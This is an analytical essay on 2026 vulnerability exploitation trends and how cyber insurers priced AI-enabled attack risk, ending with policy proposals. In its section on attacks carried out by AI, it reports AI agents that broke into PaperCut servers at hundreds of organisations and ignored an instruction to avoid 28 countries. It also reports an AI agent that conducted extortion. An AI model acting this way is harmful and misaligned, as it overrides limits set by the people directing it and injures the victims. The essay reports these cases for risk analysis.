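Researchers found far more software flaws in 2026 than in 2025, many of them with the help of AI, but attackers exploited only somewhat more. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, counted 105% more published flaws than a year earlier and 37% more additions to the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws known to have been exploited. Microsoft issued about 100 security advisories a month before June and 1,415 in October. On the day the October advisories came out, Talos counted only one of the flaws as exploited, but attackers had not yet had time to study the patches.

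VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first emerged between January and June 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives a total of 884 for 2025, which implies about 434 in the first half of 2025 and a year-on-year increase of about 14%. Anthropic's announcement came more than halfway through the first half of 2026.

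These counts depend heavily on who keeps the list. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 exploited flaws, compared with 82 in CISA's catalogue. CISA can also miss attacks on software that many small organisations use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) described attacks on a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November. Almost four weeks later, CISA had listed none of them.

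VulnCheck's other headline figure, the ratio of exploited to published flaws, fell from 1.9% to 1.4% in a year. This is weak evidence that the danger receded. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate this ratio.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. Its researcher Garrity concluded that frontier models had so far been more likely to help defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But 14 of 1,061 is 1.3%, almost the same as the rate for all flaws, so a low rate of exploitation is normal however a flaw is found.

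### How fast they used them

In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For high-severity flaws, Townsend (2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*) reported an average of three days. Fast exploitation was already common in CISA's figures from 2021.

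Among the flaws in VulnCheck's data, the share that attackers exploited on or before publication day fell from 29% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*. The share was 23.6% in 2024. The drop since 2025 may be because AI helps attackers most after a patch appears, when a model can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

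Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. However, part of the acceleration came before the spring tests. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, and no model had finished AISI's range by then.

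### Attacks in which AI did the work

On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack PaperCut, print-management software that schools and offices use. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents built a test lab, wrote attack code for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

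*AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) summarised other cases from Anthropic's September threat report for insurers. A hacktivist using stolen access to Claude breached at least 14 of 42 target organisations. At one company, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters were stealing data in bulk within two to three hours of getting in. In a separate campaign called JADEPUFFER, a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest, including the extortion.

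These cases prove that criminals can automate whole attacks, but not that they usually do. Townsend reported that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Suppose none of those incidents would have happened without AI. The total would then have been higher by

*0.08 ÷ (1 − 0.08) ≈ 8.7%*

If incidents cost the same on average, that raises a £4,000 expected loss to about £4,350. The true share could be higher than 8%, because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker had a model's help. But some of the 8% would have happened without that help.

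### What insurers paid

The newest detailed claims figures are for 2025. *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (Coker, 2026) reported that large and mid-sized companies insured by Chubb made fewer but costlier claims. In Britain and the rest of Europe, the average cost of a claim rose by 34% for mid-sized companies and 98% for large ones (*Fewer claims, bigger bills*, Heaton, 2026). So Chubb's total bill per large customer there rose unless the number of claims fell by about half.

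Small firms did worse, claiming more often in both the United States and Europe, and their average European claim rose from about $51,000 to $83,000. Because claims became both more frequent and larger, the expected loss per small European customer must have risen by more than 63%. Those figures come from one insurer, and a few large claims can skew an average. Chubb also attributes much of the higher cost of claims to lawsuits and regulatory work after data leaks, which have little to do with how well an AI model can hack.

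Other records differ on whether claims and incidents became more frequent. American claims per policy fell in 2025, and Marsh's European clients had fewer incidents, according to Insurance Business' *Europe cyber incidents fall, but severity keeps insurers cautious* (2026). But Rosanes cites the broker Lockton's finding that incidents became more frequent.

Any early total for 2026 will look too low, because companies report some claims late. Actuaries correct for this with

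*estimated final claims = claims reported so far ÷ share normally reported by this date*

If an insurer has received 60 claims for 2026 and normally has 75% of a year's claims by this point, it should expect 80 in total. If the final total for 2025 was 66, that is a rise of 21%, even though the count so far looks like a fall. The cost of claims takes even longer to settle. Hemenway (2026), in *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, reported signs of eventual "adverse development", meaning that old claims turn out to cost more than the insurer set aside.

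Claims also leave out attacks that defenders stopped. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempted break-ins succeed one year and 20 of 1,500 the next. At the first year's success rate, 30 would have succeeded in the second, so better defences prevented ten losses that insurers won't record. This calculation requires a count of attempts that doesn't depend on how well companies defend themselves, which decoy systems can provide. Baines's company put deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR online in seven countries and recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, from only 12 internet addresses. If researchers ran similar decoys every year, they could tell a fall in attacks from an improvement in defence.

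### The case that insurers and companies were complacent

AI models' measured capability rose quickly in 2026, while cyber insurance prices fell or, in the United States, stopped falling. Cameron Brown and Daniel Carr, underwriting specialists at the reinsurer Ariel Re, objected strongly to this pricing in Insurance Day's *AI, cyber risk and the pace of loss*. They argued that past claims are out of date when attackers speed up, and called waiting for confirmation "delay dressed as discipline". They expected faster attacks on widely used software to cause simultaneous losses, particularly through companies that manage IT for many small firms.

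Insurers' results show how far losses could rise before exceeding the usual target. Hinton reported that the American loss ratio was 53% in 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge of the pandemic. If prices then fell by 2% and claims did not change, the ratio would be about 54%. Losses per policy would then have to rise by 11% to push it above 60%, the top of the usual target range. If they doubled, claims would exceed premiums.

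So American insurers were in effect assuming that losses per policy would not rise by much more than a tenth. Rapid7's 8% figure implies an increase of at most 8.7%, just within that margin. If investigators missed half of the AI-assisted incidents, the true share would be 16% and losses could rise by as much as 19%, more than insurers had assumed.

The PaperCut campaign supports Brown and Carr's warning about correlated losses, since one product exposed all 395 victims, but it was small for the insurance market. Even if every victim were insured and lost $83,000, Chubb's European average for a small firm, the total would be about $33 million, or 0.2% of projected worldwide cyber premium. A similar attack would need nearly 20,000 insured victims to use up a tenth of that premium. A more common product could expose that many, and whether insurers charge enough for that risk matters more than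 what they paid in PaperCut claims.

The evidence of complacency is strongest for small firms. Chubb's small customers had the sharpest one-year jump in claims in five years, according to Intelligent Insurer's *SME cyber claims post their sharpest single-year jump in five years*, and average British cyber insurance prices fell the following year. William Altman of the risk modelling firm CyberCube explained how AI could make this worse in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026). Ransomware attacks used to need a team, and small firms were safe because they were not worth the team's time. If an AI agent does the work for almost nothing, small firms become worth attacking. But in July Altman called this "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses."

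### Why "behind the frontier" does not mean safe

CAISI's finding that a Chinese open-weight model was eight months behind the best American ones is only partly reassuring. The PaperCut campaign used a cheap open-weight model, which didn't need to find an unknown flaw because the software's makers had already disclosed two that many users had not yet patched.

CAISI's scoring method shows why a large gap in ability can make little difference against easy targets, such as a school with an unpatched print server. The 460-point gap cut the chance of success on a hard task from 93% to 50%. But if the leading model succeeds at an easy task 99.5% of the time, its odds are 199 to 1. The weaker model's odds are a fourteenth of that, about 14 to 1, which is still a 93% chance of success.

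How far freely available models lag behind the best ones matters to a well-defended bank, which may have some months before criminals can use what the best models can do now. A small firm has more reason to ask whether any freely available model can already break into its systems. An attacker can also try hundreds of targets, so a weaker model can still be useful even if it fails at some of them.

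### The case that they overreacted

Brown and Carr also stressed the opposite case. An attacker needs a motive and a workable plan as well as a capable model, and criminals have rarely lacked flaws to exploit. The models do worse against active defenders, which AISI's range did not have. On this view, officials who summoned bank chiefs in April were responding to a simulated break-in at a network unlike any large bank's.

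Marketing may explain some of the urgency in April. Critics argue that Anthropic gained attention by calling its model too dangerous to release, and that security companies then used the alarm to sell products. Security companies do have a commercial interest, and even Talos, which argued against panic, recommended Cisco products in the same post. But AISI confirmed the model's main abilities and soon found similar ones in OpenAI's model. By August, attackers were using an open-weight model, which developers' publicity doesn't explain.

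Rushed patching could do more harm than good. Even if nobody installs a bad patch, reviewing so many advisories takes time. If a security team spends 20 minutes on each Microsoft advisory, 100 take about 33 hours and October's 1,415 take 472 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks for one person. Few companies use every affected product, and software can sort much of the list, but a team that treats every advisory as an emergency will still have less time for the few flaws that attackers use.

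There is little sign that companies as a whole patched too fast. Moody's found that flaws known to be under attack took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Attackers reached high-severity flaws in three days on average. Some banks may have caused outages by rushing patches, but confirming this would require incident reports that separate failed updates from attacks.

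The worry about neglected basic controls has more support. Rapid7 saw no AI in 92% of the incidents it tracked, and in the IANS survey AI was the top priority for new money while most budgets did not grow. In the second quarter, 62% of exploited flaws needed no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Rapid7. Training staff to spot fake emails does not help against those attacks, but patching and taking systems off the public internet do. A company that bought an AI product instead of taking these steps responded poorly to a valid warning, but it did not necessarily spend too much.

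### Why insurers might lean too hard on a public test

Insurers could overreact as a group even if each one acts sensibly. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied people who want to be right but also want to match one another. Insurers have both motives, because one that charges much more than its rivals loses customers and one that charges much less attracts too many bad risks.

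In insurance terms, each insurer tries to minimise

*(1 − r) × (its price − the right price)² + r × (its distance from others' prices − the average insurer's distance)*

where *r*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match. Everyone sees the same public signal, such as an AISI result, and each insurer also has private information, such as its own claims. Both contain random errors. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, α for the public signal and β for the private one. The insurers end up giving the public signal a weight of

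*α ÷ (α + β(1 − r))*

If the two are equally precise (α = β = 1) and *r* is 0.5, the weight is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds. An insurer that cared only about being right would use a weight of one half.

For example, suppose a public test points to a 40% price rise and an insurer's own claims point to 10%. If the insurer weights them equally, it estimates 25%. It can't see its rivals' claims, but its best guess is that they point to 25% on average. Its rivals have also seen the test, so it expects them to estimate about 32.5%, halfway between 25% and 40%. It therefore raises its figure to be closer to theirs and, after accounting for rivals reasoning the same way, settles at 30%. No insurer has made a mistake, but any error in the test now affects every insurer's price more than it should.

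Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can even make decisions worse. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that this is very unlikely in their own model. It requires *r* to be above 0.5 and

*α ÷ β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)*

The right-hand side is at most one eighth, so improving the public signal does harm only if that signal is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information. Svensson, writing about central banks, thought it extremely unlikely that their data were so much worse than one trader's.

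The table uses their formulas, with private information at a precision of 1.

| Public signal's precision | Wish to match (*r*) | Weight on public signal | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | Any | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 1.25 |

With two equally precise signals, overweighting the public one makes prices somewhat less accurate, but they are still much more accurate than with no public signal. In the last row, the insurers would be better off without the test. Svensson's one-eighth limit applies to small improvements in an existing signal. Publishing a result is better than publishing nothing only if *α* is above *β(2r − 1)*, which is half of *β* when *r* is 0.75. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information* but noted that this threshold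 gets high as *r* approaches 1.

AISI probably meets the threshold as a source on what models can do, since few insurers could run such tests themselves. It may not meet it as a guide to claims, which insurers know much more about. However, the model assumes that insurers' private errors are independent. In 2026 most insurers' claims records shared a gap, because almost all the data predated capable AI attackers. Morris and colleagues gave an example in which a less precise public signal does more good because its errors are unrelated to those in private information. A laboratory test that uses no claims data has that advantage.

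Cyber insurance prices did not jump after AISI's results, so insurers evidently did not overreact to them. Rivals' prices are also public, and they were falling in a soft market. Insurers may have underreacted to the tests because they wanted to match one another's prices.

### Making test results more useful

AISI's planned ranges with active defenders would address the most common objection to its results. The score would then depend on which defences AISI chose, and a failed attack might reassure companies without similar defences. AISI could avoid this by running each model on the same network with and without defenders. Underwriters could also use the difference in scores to estimate what monitoring is worth.

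Evaluators could state their uncertainty more plainly. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and readers who know this should give the result less weight. The freezing-weather experiment suggests that people can use probabilities. But a range this wide can justify almost any price, and it covers only luck in the test, not the larger uncertainty about whether real networks resemble the simulated one. More attempts would narrow the range and cost only about $85 each for a model like Opus 4.6.

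AISI could help companies that have no specialist to interpret a score by recommending a specific action for each finding. Its test of GPT-6 Astra came close to this, because it measured how much one extra line of instructions reduced unauthorised attacks. For the range, the recommendation might be "if nobody answers your security alarms at night, arrange for someone to do so". But AISI knows less about a company's costs than the company does, and supervisors could turn its suggestions into expectations that firms had no chance to comment on. AISI could reduce these risks by stating which companies the advice is for and how much the action helped in testing.

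Insurers would gain most from shared data on real incidents. A researcher needs about 900 incidents before a change and 900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AI's share of incidents from 8% to 12%, and many insurers see fewer than that. But companies may fear that reporting incidents will lead to lawsuits or higher premiums, and a report that describes an unpatched flaw can help attackers. A trusted body could remove names and wait for the patch before sharing details, though this would delay the data.

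### The four measures in the CSIS paper

Allen made four proposals in September 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He focused mainly on insurance for companies whose own AI causes harm, so his proposals would affect ordinary cyber policies less directly.

Allen would start with a database of AI incidents at NIST, modeled on the American aviation system in which pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from punishment. A law would need to require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, because they have the most reason to hide those. Even Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI well, want regulators to require standard incident data. Allen thinks AI incidents are safer to share than cyber incidents, since a report that a chatbot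 invented a medical code doesn't help attackers. But an insurer that wants to know how criminals use AI needs more sensitive reports than that.

Allen also proposes that the NAIC convene state and federal officials before standard AI exclusions become entrenched. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use them. The officials would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify the resulting gaps in cover and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Allen admits that a deadline would prompt some new exclusions, as happened when Lloyd's required clarity about cyber cover, but companies would at least learn about the gaps before they had a loss.

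Allen's third measure is a federal backstop for catastrophes, based on the American system for nuclear accidents. Insurers and developers would pay first, an industry fund second and the government last. Allen cites an industry proposal for about $500 million in the first layer and a fund in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion fund, the government would pay $9.5 billion of a $30 billion loss. The main objection is moral hazard, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. The private layers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Congress would also have to define the trigger precisely, and Allen concedes that nobody can set the amounts responsibly without loss data.

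The last proposal is to license independent organisations that check companies' AI systems against set standards. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a pilot from July 2027. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the checkers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This reply is only partly convincing, because a checker could still lose a client by being strict. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's research.

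Abraham and Sharkey predict that an AI insurance market will develop anyway. Allen replies that better information would speed this up and that an unused government backstop would cost nothing. The second claim is too strong, because a government guarantee can change how much risk companies take even if it never pays out.

Two other proposals would draw on the industry's money and expertise. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggested that AI developers form and jointly own a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each developer would then lose money when another was careless. But the developers are also competitors, and might hide their failures from one another or agree on lenient standards.

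Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposed that the US government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. These estimates would depend on guesses about how many systems would fail at once. For cyber cover, though, an insurer would have to count how many of its customers rely on the same software, which it could do without knowing how likely the disaster is.
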